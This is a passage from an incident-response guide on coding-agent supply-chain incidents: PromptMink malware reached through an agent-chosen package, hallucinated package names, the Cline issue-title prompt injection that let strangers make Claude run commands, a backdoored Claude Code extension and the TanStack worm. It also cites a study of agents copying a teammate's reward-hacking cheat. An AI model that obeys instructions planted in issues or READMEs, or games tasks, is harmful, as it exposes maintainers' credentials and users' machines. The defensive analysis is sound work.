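Authorship does matter when the team wants to look for different flaws from the same source. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi and Turzo, 2026) examines 675 security-related submissions, drawn from more than 33,000 pull requests by coding agents. A small set of weaknesses recurred in them, including injection flaws like Snowflake's and path traversal, which lets a user reach files outside the intended folder. If a transcript shows that an agent wrote the unsafe lines, the team could reasonably start by checking its other work for these weaknesses.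 However, the study covers agents in general and does not establish that an agent that has written one injection flaw is especially likely to have written more.

A wrong attribution misdirects this search. If Snowflake had relied on Wiz's first account, it might have reviewed Copilot Autofix's other fixes and ignored the engineer's other workflow changes. Where the entry is "unknown", the team should review the engineer's other changes from the same period, whether or not they carry an AI signature, and any work by agents running under the engineer's accounts at the time. This takes longer than checking one author's changes, but it can wait until the flaw is fixed and the token no longer works, so the extra hours don't prolong the exposure.

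## PromptMink and react-codeshift: agents that choose bad packages

A malicious package can do harm as soon as a coding agent installs it or runs the tests, whereas Snowflake's flaw did nothing until somebody exploited it. Two cases from early 2026 involve agents and bad packages. In the PromptMink campaign, a project added a real, useful-looking package that brought malware with it. In the react-codeshift case, a model made up a package name, which people copied into more than 200 repositories before anybody had published anything under it.

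### A clean package with malware beneath it

PromptMink is malware that the security company ReversingLabs found in packages on npm. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) attributes it to Famous Chollima, a hacking group linked to North Korea, and traces it into openpaw-graveyard, an AI agent that trades cryptocurrency. The agent's developers seem to have built it for a hackathon on the Solana blockchain, and they also published it on npm. On 28 February 2026, a commit added @solana-launchpad/sdk to the project as a dependency and listed Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's models, as co-author.

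The new dependency contained no malicious code. Socket's *@solana-launchpad/sdk*, an entry in the security company's package index, shows that a developer or an agent would have found a toolkit for services that launch new crypto tokens, with an install command and sample code. Most of the toolkit's own dependencies were well-known packages such as axios, but another, @validate-sdk/v2, was presented as a data validator and stole secrets. According to The Hacker News, openpaw-graveyard depends on @solana-launchpad/sdk, which depends on @validate-sdk/v2. A reviewer reading the project's own list of dependencies would therefore have seen @solana-launchpad/sdk but not @validate-sdk/v2.

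This arrangement let the attackers replace the malware without giving up the package that people had started to trust. Their original payload, the package that did the stealing, was called @hash-validator/v2. When npm removed it on 7 October 2025, they published the same code that day as @validate-sdk/v2, with the same version number, 1.22.11. They then released a new version of the outer package, @solana-launchpad/sdk, that pointed to the new name. On 20 November, the day the security company JFrog published a report on another part of the campaign, the attackers switched a second outer package to @validate-sdk/v2. Pezo counted 60 packages in more than 300 versions over seven months.

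### What the malware took and left behind

The early payload searched the folder it ran in, and every folder below that, for .env and .json files, and sent them to the attackers. Developers commonly keep passwords and service keys in .env files, and Solana's own tools store a wallet's private key in a JSON file. Later versions did more, as Pezo's analysis shows:

| Version of @validate-sdk/v2 | Released | What was new | What responders should check |
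| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.22.11 | 7 October 2025 | Stole .env and .json files | Every secret in those files |
| 1.22.17 | Late February 2026 | Hid the malware in a program of about 85 MB and chose files more carefully | The same secrets |
| 1.22.27 | About two weeks later | Added the attackers' SSH key on Linux | The list of keys that may log in |
| 1.22.30 | 24 March 2026 | Stole whole projects, and added an SSH key on Windows too | Source code, any secrets inside it, and SSH keys on Windows |

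SSH is the standard way to log in to another machine from a command line. On Linux, a file called authorized_keys lists the keys whose holders may log in without a password. Once the attackers had added their key to that file, they could log in even if the developer deleted the package and changed the password.

Responders therefore need to know exactly which version each machine installed, and when. On the day of the openpaw-graveyard commit, the newest payload was version 1.22.16 or 1.22.17, and neither planted an SSH key. But npm packages usually accept newer versions of their dependencies. If @solana-launchpad/sdk did so, someone who first installed openpaw-graveyard in April could have received malware that the developers never had on their machines.

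### What nobody has shown about the model's choice

Pezo believes the attackers were writing for AI agents. They published many packages, each with a README that praised it at length. An attacker can test a README on a model before releasing it, which is hard to do with a human victim. Pezo also says the packages have deceived coding agents more successfully than people. Besides openpaw-graveyard, he found one other apparent user, a bot called Zora on Moltbook, a site where AI agents post. In January 2026, Zora wrote that @solana-launchpad/sdk had a function it needed to create a cryptocurrency.

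The theory is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. For openpaw-graveyard, the only evidence is a co-author line and the style of the READMEs, and the Snowflake case showed that a co-author line proves little about who wrote what. Nobody has published the prompt or the session transcript. Claude may have searched npm and chosen the package based on its README, but the developer may equally have asked for it by name, or the agent may have copied it from a tutorial. Two users are also too few to compare agents with people, especially as nobody knows how many people chose the package without an agent. Socket's count of 59 downloads in a week in spring 2026 doesn't help, because automatic scanners download packages too.

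A company investigating its own incident can do better if it has kept the transcript. It should find where the package name first appears. If the name came from a search, other agents doing similar work may find the same package. If the developer supplied it, someone should ask where they got it. If an instruction file supplied it, the file needs correcting. As at Snowflake, the clean-up should not wait for the answer.

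### Tracing the whole dependency tree

Searching openpaw-graveyard's direct dependencies for @validate-sdk/v2 would have found nothing. Responders have to check the whole dependency tree, including the packages that other packages bring in. In a JavaScript project, `npm ls @validate-sdk/v2 --package-lock-only` reads the lockfile and prints every path to the payload. Responders should not reinstall the project to inspect its dependencies, because that could infect another machine.

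The search has to include old lockfiles and abandoned branches as well as the current lockfile, because an agent may have installed the package on a branch that nobody merged, or removed it an hour later. It should also cover the lockfile's "resolved" field, which records the address from which npm fetched each package. In a related campaign, according to The Hacker News, every package came from npm except the malicious one, which came from a GitHub repository that the attackers had set up. Somebody checking only package names could have missed it.

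Public databases are a poor substitute for this work. Around the time of the commit, the payload's entry on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source packages, listed no packages that depended on @validate-sdk/v2, although @solana-launchpad/sdk had depended on it since October. The entry also showed 23,756 GitHub stars. The payload had only 153 downloads in the previous month, so the stars almost certainly belonged to someone else's popular project that the attackers had linked to.

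Vulnerability scanners can mislead too. In May, ReversingLabs' scan page for the outer package, *@solana-launchpad/sdk*, flagged it as malware but reported no known vulnerabilities. These results are consistent because a vulnerability is a flaw in legitimate software. But a team whose scanner checks only for vulnerabilities would have seen a clean result.

Responders also have to trace the compromise downstream. Because openpaw-graveyard was on npm, anyone who installed it also received the payload. A team that has published such a package should withdraw the affected releases and tell users which ones they were. It should also tell users to inspect their machines, because upgrading to a clean release would not remove a planted SSH key.

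### Treating every machine that ran the install as exposed

Responders can use the dependency tree to list projects, but they then have to list the machines for each one: the laptop where the agent worked, the laptops of colleagues who tried the branch, the build pipeline's machines, and any cloud environment where an agent ran the tests. Pezo does not describe PromptMink as a worm, which would spread from package to package by itself, so the list of machines can start with those that installed one of the campaign's packages.

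OSV's *MAL-2026-5495* (2026), a record in a public database of vulnerabilities and malicious packages, advises treating any computer with @solana-launchpad/sdk installed or running as "fully compromised" and changing all its secrets from a different computer. That may be too strict for some machines. Pezo's description suggests that the theft begins when a program loads the payload and uses its functions, so a machine that only downloaded the files may have had nothing stolen. For the same reason, blocking install scripts, as npm 12 does, would probably not have stopped the theft.

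Still, the strict rule is the right default, because a coding agent normally runs the program or its tests after adding a dependency, which can load the malware. To clear a machine, a team would have to show that nothing loaded the package between installation and removal, and the machine's own logs are poor evidence if an attacker may have controlled it.

Responders should isolate the machine before replacing its secrets, and copy the disk and the session transcript before cleaning anything. Unlike a stolen password, a stolen cryptocurrency wallet key can't be revoked, so the owner has to move the money to a new wallet, from a clean machine, before the thief takes it.

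Besides deleting the package, responders should compare the SSH keys on the machine with those its owner recognises, and check the login records for anyone who used an unfamiliar key. If the machine had version 1.22.30 or later, they should assume that the attackers have the source code, including any passwords developers wrote in it. According to OSV, an outsider may have had full control of the computer, so rebuilding it from a clean image is safer than removing only the leftovers that Pezo found.

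### Blocking the outer package too

Blocking only the payload fails if the attackers rename it, which they had already done once, within a day. In March 2026 they added another payload, @slackgram/logger, to the outer package's dependencies. *@solana-launchpad/sdk*, the security company Snyk's page on the outer package, dates a new release to 18 March, the same week. A rule blocking @validate-sdk/v2 would not have stopped @slackgram/logger. Snyk now marks every version of the outer package as malicious, including those with no harmful code of their own.

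Teams should write the rule themselves on the day they learn of the campaign. OSV's record for the outer package appeared on 10 June, six weeks after Pezo's report and more than three months after the commit, so a scanner relying on it would have found no match until then. Pezo names five other outer packages, which also belong on the list. The best place for the rule is the company's package proxy, if it has one. All downloads pass through this server, so the rule also covers agents whose settings nobody has checked.

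### A command for a package nobody had published

In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, describes a bad package name that began as a model's mistake, with no attacker involved. Eriksen was looking for commands that used npx, a tool that downloads an npm package and runs it in one step. More than 200 GitHub repositories contained the command `npx react-codeshift`, but npm had no package called react-codeshift. Eriksen concludes that a language model combined the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

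He traced the command to a single commit from 17 October 2025, which added 47 AI-written skills to a public collection. A skill is a file of instructions that teaches an agent how to do one kind of task. At least two of the 47 contained the command, which looked entirely normal. People then copied the collection. About 100 of the copies were forks (personal copies of a GitHub repository) that kept the file in its original place. One user put it into more than 30 repositories, and somebody translated it into Japanese.

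On 14 January 2026, Eriksen registered the name himself and published a harmless placeholder. By then, 237 repositories contained the name. All 237 trace back to the same commit, so the count measures how widely the name was copied and can't be used to estimate how often models make this mistake.

Eriksen also wanted to know whether anyone was running the command. A new package that nobody needs normally gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from scanners and mirror sites, and then none. His placeholder got about 74, then one to four a day for the next five days. He takes these later downloads as proof that agents were following the skill. They suggest that something was still requesting the package, but download counts don't show whether it was an agent or a person pasting the command from the file.

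For responders, the date of registration matters most. Before 14 January, the command failed. From then on, it would have run whatever the name's owner published. A company that finds the command in its files should therefore compare the date the package first appeared with the dates its agents ran the command. If nobody has registered the name yet, no machine needs cleaning, but the instruction is still dangerous and the company should remove it.

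An npx command is also harder to trace than an ordinary dependency, because npx keeps the package in a cache outside the project and adds nothing to the lockfile. Responders have to look in session transcripts, command histories, the proxy's download logs and the npx cache on each machine. Eriksen recommends searching the code for "npx react-codeshift". Searching for the package name alone would be better, because one of the copies he found used bunx, an alternative to npx that fetches the same packages.

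The bad name can also come from official documentation instead of a model. Eriksen's *npx Confusion* reports that the documentation of MikroORM, a database tool, included instructions to run a package that did not exist. An agent following those instructions could install whatever a stranger later published under that name.

### How often models invent package names

The best-known measurement is now mostly of historical interest. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024; USENIX Security 2025) tested 16 models on Python and JavaScript tasks. Some were questions from Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers generated 576,000 code samples, collected the package names from any install commands, and asked each model which packages its code needed. They compared the names with lists from npm and from PyPI,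 the main Python registry.

Of 2.23 million package names that models generated, 19.7 per cent did not exist. The average rate of nonexistent names was 5.2 per cent for commercial models and 21.7 per cent for open ones. Anyone can register an unclaimed name on the package registries, so an attacker can collect names that models tend to invent and publish malware under them. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

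In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and checked the package names against the live registries in November. Each model invented between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the names it gave. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the commercial ones. The figures show that models newer than those of 2024 still invented package names. They are not an error rate for today's coding agents, because stronger models have appeared since and Churilov did not test agents, which can search a registry before they choose.

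Within about six months, somebody had registered only 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or roughly 1 per cent. At least one of these packages carried malware, but Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and researchers sometimes register such names to protect them, as Eriksen did. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had once belonged to malicious packages that the registries later removed. A company should therefore keep a malicious name blocked after the registry removes the package, because an agent may suggest it again.

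Checking that a package exists doesn't show that it is safe, because attackers publish packages too. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer and found that half of the names its detector flagged were already on PyPI, as poor-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. A reviewer should also check who published the package, how old it is, and whether the project it claims to come from links back to it.

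Models are also poor at rejecting a false package name that someone else supplies, as a faulty skill does to the agent reading it. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models with a request from a user on a deadline who wanted help with an npm package that does not exist. Sixteen models treated the package as real, and one of them provided an install command, sample code and a security tip.

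### Why the same error comes back

Five sessions of the same model are much more likely than five developers to make the same mistake when choosing a package for the same job. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 requests that had produced an invented package name and reran each one ten times. The same name came back all ten times in 43 per cent of cases and never came back in 39 per cent.

A model writes by repeatedly choosing the next piece of text, and it can be restricted to the most probable options. When Spracklen and colleagues did this, the rate of invented package names rose slightly. They conclude that an invented name is often the model's most probable answer rather than a rare slip. If so, another developer who makes the same request will probably get the same name.

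Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skills That Don't Exist*, found the same pattern when they asked for skills instead of packages. When a request led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to invent a name, it repeated its most frequent invention 7.8 times in ten on average. Some smaller open models repeated theirs only about twice in ten. The researchers then published a harmless skill under a name that Claude Code kept inventing and repeated the original request. Claude Code recommended the name, and when they told it to install the skill, it found their copy on GitHub and installed it.

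A different model may make the same mistake, though it usually won't. Churilov found 104 package names that all five models had invented, perhaps because the models had learned from the same web pages. Shared instructions spread errors more reliably, since any agent that loads the react-codeshift skill reads the same command. Insecure code already in the project can also spread errors, as in the ETH Zurich experiment. Agents may also copy one another's bad behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that 94 per cent of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat on a programming task cheated too.

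### Searching the agent's other work

When responders find one bad package, they should therefore search all work that shares its likely cause. The quickest step is to search for the package's exact name, and the names of related packages, in every repository, branch, skill and transcript the company holds. This takes minutes, and responders should do it on the first day, even if the agent's choice of package looks like an accident.

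The search then widens in three directions:

- **The same model.** List the packages that agents using this model have added and that the company had never used before. Check the publisher and age of each one.
- **The same instructions.** Find every project that loads the same skill or agent configuration file, and check every other package that the file names. A company using the collection that Eriksen traced should check all 47 skills, since a single commit added them, apparently without review.
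- **The same type of task.** After PromptMink, this would mean looking at other cryptocurrency projects, where an agent searching for similar functions might have found one of the other outer packages.

Rerunning the original request can help responders decide how much effort to put into the wider search. If the same package name comes back in three fresh sessions, other developers have probably received it too. The search should go ahead even if the name doesn't come back, because a few clean reruns are weak evidence and an earlier session may already have left the name in another project.

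Agents can't reliably check their own choices. Three of the four models that Spracklen and colleagues tested could tell real package names from invented ones more than 75 per cent of the time. But when Yuan and colleagues had models judge skill names the models had produced themselves, they did no better than chance, mostly because they rejected nearly everything, including skills that existed. A person can look up the publisher in a minute or two and get a more reliable answer.

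The search will miss some copies, such as a skill on a contractor's laptop or a fork that was never corrected. The company proxy's log of blocked downloads can help responders find these. It shows which machine tried to download the package and when, and that machine's transcripts may show which instruction or request led the agent to it.

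## Cline: a hijacked agent and a credential that was not revoked

Snowflake's exposure ended when the company rotated its Jira token. Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent of the same name, also tried to rotate a token in February 2026 but deleted the wrong one. Eight days later, somebody used the token that still worked to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. The thief had probably obtained the token through another agent, which Cline used to sort incoming issues and which strangers could get to run commands.

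### From an issue title to the publishing tokens

On 21 December 2025, Cline added a workflow that had Claude investigate and reply to each new issue in its GitHub repository. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, its title went directly into Claude's prompt, and Claude could use a shell. Rizwan (2026), in Cline's *Post-mortem*, compares this to giving every GitHub user shell access.

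At Cline, a stranger had to persuade Claude to run a command, whereas at Snowflake the shell could execute a stranger's issue title as code. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan, describes a test on a copy of the Cline repository in which an issue title told Claude to install a package. Claude installed it in every attempt, and the package's install script then ran commands that Claude had no chance to inspect.

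The workflow could read the code and write to issues, but it could not change the code or publish anything. The only secret it held directly was the key for using Claude. However, it shared a cache with more powerful workflows. A cache keeps files such as downloaded dependencies so that later builds can reuse them. On GitHub, every workflow that runs on a repository's main branch can read and write the same cache, even if its own file has no caching instructions.

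GitHub does not let a workflow overwrite a cache entry, but it deletes old entries when the cache gets too full. Someone controlling the issue workflow could fill the cache until GitHub deleted the genuine files, then save tampered ones in their place. Cline's nightly release workflow would later load those files and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing tokens.

The tokens for nightly releases could also publish ordinary releases. The VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX, two stores for editor extensions, tie each token to a publisher, and Cline's nightly and ordinary extensions had the same publisher. On npm, both kinds of release belonged to the same package.

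To find out what a hijacked agent could reach, responders should therefore check its own permissions, then list every place it can write to, including caches, and every job that reads from those places. They should treat those jobs' credentials as exposed and find out everything each credential can do, including things the team doesn't normally use it for.

It is still uncertain whether the thief took this route. Khan found odd failures in Cline's nightly release workflow between 31 January and 3 February. They matched a known trace of Cacheract, a tool Khan had published to demonstrate cache tampering. He concluded that somebody had probably tampered with Cline's cache, but he couldn't tell whether they had got in through the issue workflow, or whether they were an attacker or another researcher. The Hacker News presents the full chain as fact, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident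 1680* says an unknown actor "reportedly" used it. "Reportedly" fits the evidence better, because nobody has published a log or session transcript in which Cline's agent follows a planted instruction.

### Five unanswered messages

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January through GitHub's private reporting form and emailed Cline's security contact the same day. He emailed a Cline developer on 8 January, messaged the chief executive on 18 January and sent another email on 7 February. The only response was a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and within 30 minutes Cline removed the workflow and began rotating credentials.

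Cline could have removed the workflow on any of the previous 39 days. The odd failures began on 31 January, so a response in the first four weeks might well have prevented the theft. Snowflake, by comparison, repaired its workflow on the day Wiz reported the problem.

Cline admitted to Khan that its response time had been unacceptable. According to Rizwan, it is now setting up a formal process with response deadlines, and somebody will monitor both the security address and GitHub's private reports. A team that runs agents in its build pipeline should also let whoever reads those reports switch off a workflow before anyone has confirmed the flaw. Pausing an agent that sorts issues does little harm, since people can sort them by hand for a few days.

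Reports that arrive after the fix need the same attention. On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed Khan to say that they had Cline's npm and Open VSX credentials and that both still worked. Khan forwarded the claim to Cline, which replied the next day that it had rotated every publishing credential and that the old ones were no longer valid. In fact, the old npm token still worked. Cline later said it had replaced the Open VSX token correctly, so the sender was probably wrong about that one. Cline could have checked the claim in a few minutes by testing the old tokens, without having to trust the sender.

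### The token that the management page did not show

After deleting the wrong npm token, Cline staff checked npm's token management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens. The exposed token was still active, but the page did not list it.

Rizwan does not explain why. One possible reason is that npm tokens belong to user accounts, so the organisation's page may omit some tokens that can publish its packages. The empty list might also have been a warning, because the page was clearly incomplete if Cline's pipeline still needed an npm token at that point.

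Cline's new rule is to verify a rotation against the credential itself. Staff have to match its fingerprint, a short value that identifies a token without revealing it, and test that the revocation worked. For a publishing token, a team could do this in four steps:

1. Find the secret that the exposed workflow used, and match it to an entry in the issuer's records.
2. Use the old token for a harmless request, such as asking npm which account it belongs to. The request should succeed.
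3. Revoke the token.
4. Send the same request again. It should fail, with an error saying that the token is invalid.

The request before revocation is worth the extra minute because, without it, a failure afterwards could just mean that someone had mistyped the token or tested a different one. The fourth step would have exposed Cline's mistake, because the request would still have succeeded.

GitHub does not display a secret once it is saved, so a team that immediately overwrites a stored token may have no copy of the old one to test. The team can test the old token before overwriting it, from a clean workflow that uses no cache. If it has already overwritten the old token, the safest course is to revoke every token on every account that can publish the package, then fix whatever breaks.

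Cline has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens. It now uses trusted publishing, in which its release workflow proves its identity to npm for each release and receives temporary permission to publish. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* says that Cline already had a trusted publishing process, but the attacker bypassed it with a long-lived token. A company that adopts trusted publishing therefore also has to turn off publishing by token, as Endor Labs' Henrik Plate told The Hacker News.

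Temporary permission would not have stopped an attacker who was running code inside the release workflow, because that code could also have requested it. Cline addressed this separately by removing caches from every workflow that handles publishing credentials.

### Eight hours of version 2.3.0

The unauthorised release, cline 2.3.0, appeared on npm at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February. It differed from the previous version only in its version number and an added install script, which installed OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines. Monitoring by the security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes later, according to Rescana. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. StepSecurity estimated that the unauthorised release had been downloaded about 4,000 times by then.

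StepSecurity says that Cline's legitimate releases carried provenance attestations and that 2.3.0 had none, which was a warning sign. A company could set its package proxy to hold back any new version that lacks an attestation when earlier versions had one. This check would not catch a malicious release from a hijacked release workflow, because that release might have a valid attestation.

OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) records that Cline deprecated the bad version at 11:30 a.m. npm shows a warning for deprecated packages but still lets people download them. Endor Labs found the files still available when it wrote its report, so companies should block the version themselves.

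Updating Cline did not remove OpenClaw, so OSV tells users to look for it and uninstall it separately. Cline says OpenClaw poses no security risk, while StepSecurity calls it a particularly dangerous payload. Plate's assessment that the overall impact was low seems reasonable, because the script installed OpenClaw without starting its background service. Responders should still check whether anyone has started the service since. They should also record the installed version, because the script fetched the latest one available at the time.

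### Checking every release in the exposure window

The package was live for eight hours, but the exposure window for Cline's publishing credentials was much longer. It opened on 21 December, when Cline added the unsafe workflow, and closed on 17 February, when Cline revoked the right token. Anyone who had stolen the credentials could have published something else during those 58 days. Cline therefore checked every release from the whole period, along with the source code:

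| What Cline checked | What it compared this with | What the check could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extensions on the VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX, including nightly versions | Git tags (labels that mark the commit for a release) and the workflow runs that published them | Tampering inside a genuine run |
| Packages on npm | The source code at the matching commit, file by file | Malicious code already in the source |
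| The plugin for JetBrains editors | Git tags and successful workflow runs | Tampering inside a genuine run |
| Commits on the main branch | Authorised team members and reviewed pull requests | A harmful change that a reviewer approved |

Rizwan reports that 2.3.0 was the only unauthorised release. Other teams can copy Cline's method of checking everything the stolen credentials could have published, because it does not depend on anyone noticing a suspicious package. Cline also checked the JetBrains plugin, although that has its own repository and credentials, which the flaw never exposed.

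The check on the extensions was weaker than the check on npm packages. An attacker who tampered with the nightly workflow's cached dependencies might have changed what went into an extension, and the release would still have matched a tag and a genuine workflow run. Nobody has reported a tampered Cline extension. To rule one out, a team could rebuild each release from its commit on a clean machine, with freshly downloaded dependencies, and compare the result with the published file. Some differences, such as timestamps, are harmless, but a person has to account for each one. The nightly releases from 31 January to 3 February would have been the first to check.

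An audit should also cover every release up to the moment when a test shows that the old credential no longer works. When Cline told Khan on 11 February that users did not need to act, it had already audited its releases, including 41 npm versions, and found nothing wrong. But that audit ended on 9 February, the day Cline thought it had revoked the tokens. The lack of unauthorised releases meant only that nobody had used the stolen token yet.

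### When the agent's own software is malicious

Cline's users received a tampered copy of their coding agent, but it did little harm. On 29 October 2026, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, Cursor's marketplace served a much more dangerous altered copy of the Claude Code extension (versions 2.1.312 and 2.1.313).

The malicious extension carried the real publisher's name. Help Net Security's early report, *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), placed it on Open VSX, from which Cursor's marketplace gets its extensions. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* says that Open VSX never had it and that the attacker used a stolen credential to put the files directly into the cache that serves Cursor's marketplace. Microsoft found no sign of malicious copies in its own marketplace or on npm, according to Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる*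 (2026). Responders therefore need to know where each machine got the extension, as well as which version it has.

The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, before the developer had typed a prompt. It added the attacker's SSH key to the machine, set up scripts that would survive a restart, and tried to open a connection the attacker could use to log in. It also sent the attacker the names, but not the values, of environment variables that looked like credentials. The login connection failed on most machines because turning on the SSH service needs administrator rights, but the key and the scripts remained. Calum Hall of Phorion, the security company that found the backdoor, warns in Help Net Security that the key would work on any Mac that already allowed remote login or whose owner turned it on later.

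Cursor's *Security notice* gave users five instructions:

1. Check the machine for the attacker's SSH key, using a command in the notice.
2. Search security logs and extension installation records for other traces of the attack.
3. Isolate any machine where the malicious code ran.
4. Remove the key, the startup scripts and any open connections, and consider rebuilding the machine.
5. From a trusted machine, rotate all credentials and sessions that the affected machine could reach.

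The startup scripts run independently of the extension, so they keep running after someone uninstalls it. The notice also puts isolation before rotation.

The command in the first instruction reports that a machine is "not impacted" if it finds no key, but someone might have deleted the key and left the startup scripts running. Responders should clear a machine only after doing the wider search in the second instruction and checking whether the machine downloaded the extension during those 11 hours.

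The first notice also named only version 2.1.313. The next day, Cursor published a revised notice in Japanese, *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, which added 2.1.312 and corrected the hashes, values computed from a file's contents that identify exact copies. The Windows hash first listed for 2.1.313 belonged to 2.1.312, and the original Mac hash does not appear in the revised notice. A team that searched only for the original hashes could have missed every affected Mac. Teams should repeat their searches whenever a vendor updates its notice, and should also search for things that stay the same across versions, such as the label on the attacker's key and the address of the attacker's server.

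When the agent's software is malicious, responders start with a list of machines, because every machine that loaded the extension is affected, whatever its owner was working on. After a bad package or an insecure commit, they would instead start with the project and work out which machines it reached. The list of machines has to come from device management software, editor logs and network records, because project lockfiles don't record editor extensions or command-line tools installed for the whole machine, such as Cline's.

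Responders also shouldn't use the suspect agent to investigate or clean the machine. Hall (2026), in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*, notes that extensions run with the permissions of the editor and its user, so a malicious one can immediately read local files and source code. It could also change those files, including session transcripts, so responders should rely on logs stored elsewhere. The team should then check for activity on the developer's accounts after the installation, such as pushed commits or published packages, because an attacker's changes would appear under the developer's name. It should also inspect agent configuration files before using them again.

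Session transcripts also played a part in how the attack began. Cursor had shared some users' transcripts with Fireworks, a company that trained and ran AI models for it. An attacker obtained the access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks and copied the transcripts, a few of which contained unredacted credentials. The attacker used those credentials to reach other systems and eventually the marketplace. A company that keeps transcripts for investigations should therefore remove secrets before storing the transcripts and restrict access to them as strictly as it would to a password store.

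Cursor's clean-up went much further than Cline's first attempt. Cursor replaced every exposed credential it found, starting with the riskiest, and then every other credential in use on its internal systems. It also asked outside services to revoke customers' exposed keys, so revocation did not depend on each customer reading an email. Replacing every credential makes a team less likely to miss an exposed one, though someone still has to test that the old credentials no longer work. The attacker tried again on 1 November, three days after Cursor removed the extension, and Cursor says it blocked that attempt.

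## The TanStack worm: when revoking credentials first causes damage

Cline's staff deleted the wrong token, which left a stolen one working. Three months later, a worm spread through npm and, on some machines, installed a program that checked every minute whether a stolen GitHub token still worked. If it didn't, the program deleted the user's files, so revoking the token could be dangerous. Fewer machines were at risk than the first warnings suggested, but the danger changes the order in which responders should work.

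### Eighty-four releases in six minutes

TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building web applications. One of its packages, @tanstack/react-router, gets more than 12.7 million downloads a week, according to Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026). On 11 May 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages. TanStack's *Postmortem* explains how the attacker used the project's own release workflow to publish them.

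The attacker got in through a shared cache, as probably happened at Cline. That morning the attacker opened a pull request, and a workflow that measures the size of TanStack's code automatically built the submitted version. The job had no permission to change the repository, but it could write to the cache that the release workflow also used. It saved tampered dependencies there at 11:29. Two minutes later the attacker removed the changes from the pull request and closed it, but the tampered files stayed in the cache. At 19:15 a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow, and that workflow loaded the tampered files.

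TanStack already used trusted publishing, which Cline adopted after its own incident, so it had no long-lived npm token to steal. Instead, the malware read the workflow's temporary proof of identity from the machine's memory and used it to publish malicious packages directly to npm. This worked even though the workflow's tests failed and the workflow skipped its own publishing step.

TanStack had no alerts on its own releases and learned of the attack from an outside researcher. It says this happened about 20 minutes after the first malicious releases, but its timeline puts the researcher's report at around 19:50, closer to half an hour after them. npm does not let maintainers withdraw a version that other packages depend on, so TanStack had to ask npm's security team to remove nearly all of the malicious versions. People could still install them in the meantime.

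Responders should look for every installation of an affected version, not just those made in the minutes around publication. The official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), told teams to audit build pipelines that had installed TanStack packages between 19:20 and 19:30. But Nx, which makes development tools, traces the theft of one of its contributors' credentials to a command the contributor ran at 20:43.

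### The program that watched the token

The worm, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, collected cloud keys, SSH keys, and GitHub and npm tokens from machines that installed an affected package. It then used stolen publishing rights to release infected versions of the victim's other packages. Semgrep's *Children of Shai-Hulud* (2026) reports 403 malicious versions of 172 packages by 12 May, including packages from Mistral AI and UiPath.

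That day, what appears to be the worm's complete source code was briefly available on GitHub. Datadog Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* (2026) describes a background service in it called gh-token-monitor, which could pass for an ordinary developer tool. Every minute, the service used the stolen token to contact GitHub. If GitHub rejected the token, the service ran a command that by default deleted the user's home folder, where developers usually keep their projects and keys. The service shut itself down after 24 hours.

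The malware first tried to send stolen data to the attackers' own servers. If that failed, it created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and put the encrypted data there. It installed this service only if it used that fallback and the victim belonged to no GitHub organisation. *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine*, by the software company Infinum, reports the same restriction in an infected UiPath package that the company took apart. Since many companies add their developers to a GitHub organisation, the service was probably uncommon on work laptops.

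Reports also differ somewhat on which token was dangerous to revoke. Kurmi (2026), in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, found that the description of a newly created npm token contained a threat to wipe the owner's computer, and warned against revoking such tokens first. According to Datadog and Semgrep, however, the service checked only a GitHub token. Revoking an npm token should not have set it off, though responders could hardly have known that on the first evening.

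### No confirmed deletions

No public report confirms that the service deleted a real victim's files. Semgrep shows two public commits containing the threat, but thinks the worm's creators probably made both as tests, because the attackers' main server was still working. Two victims, OpenAI and Grafana Labs, published accounts that mention no deleted files. Two weeks after the attack, *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) still listed a verified wipe from the campaign's later malware as something to watch for.

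A victim might not have reported a deletion, or might not have known its cause. The code could delete files, and a later worm reused the idea. On 4 August, an attacker took over the npm account behind keyv and cacheable, two widely used caching libraries. *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) describes a similar service in that worm, except that the attackers could change its command remotely. The command might delete files, reinstall the malware or do nothing, and a responder could not tell which in advance.

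### The order of the first four steps

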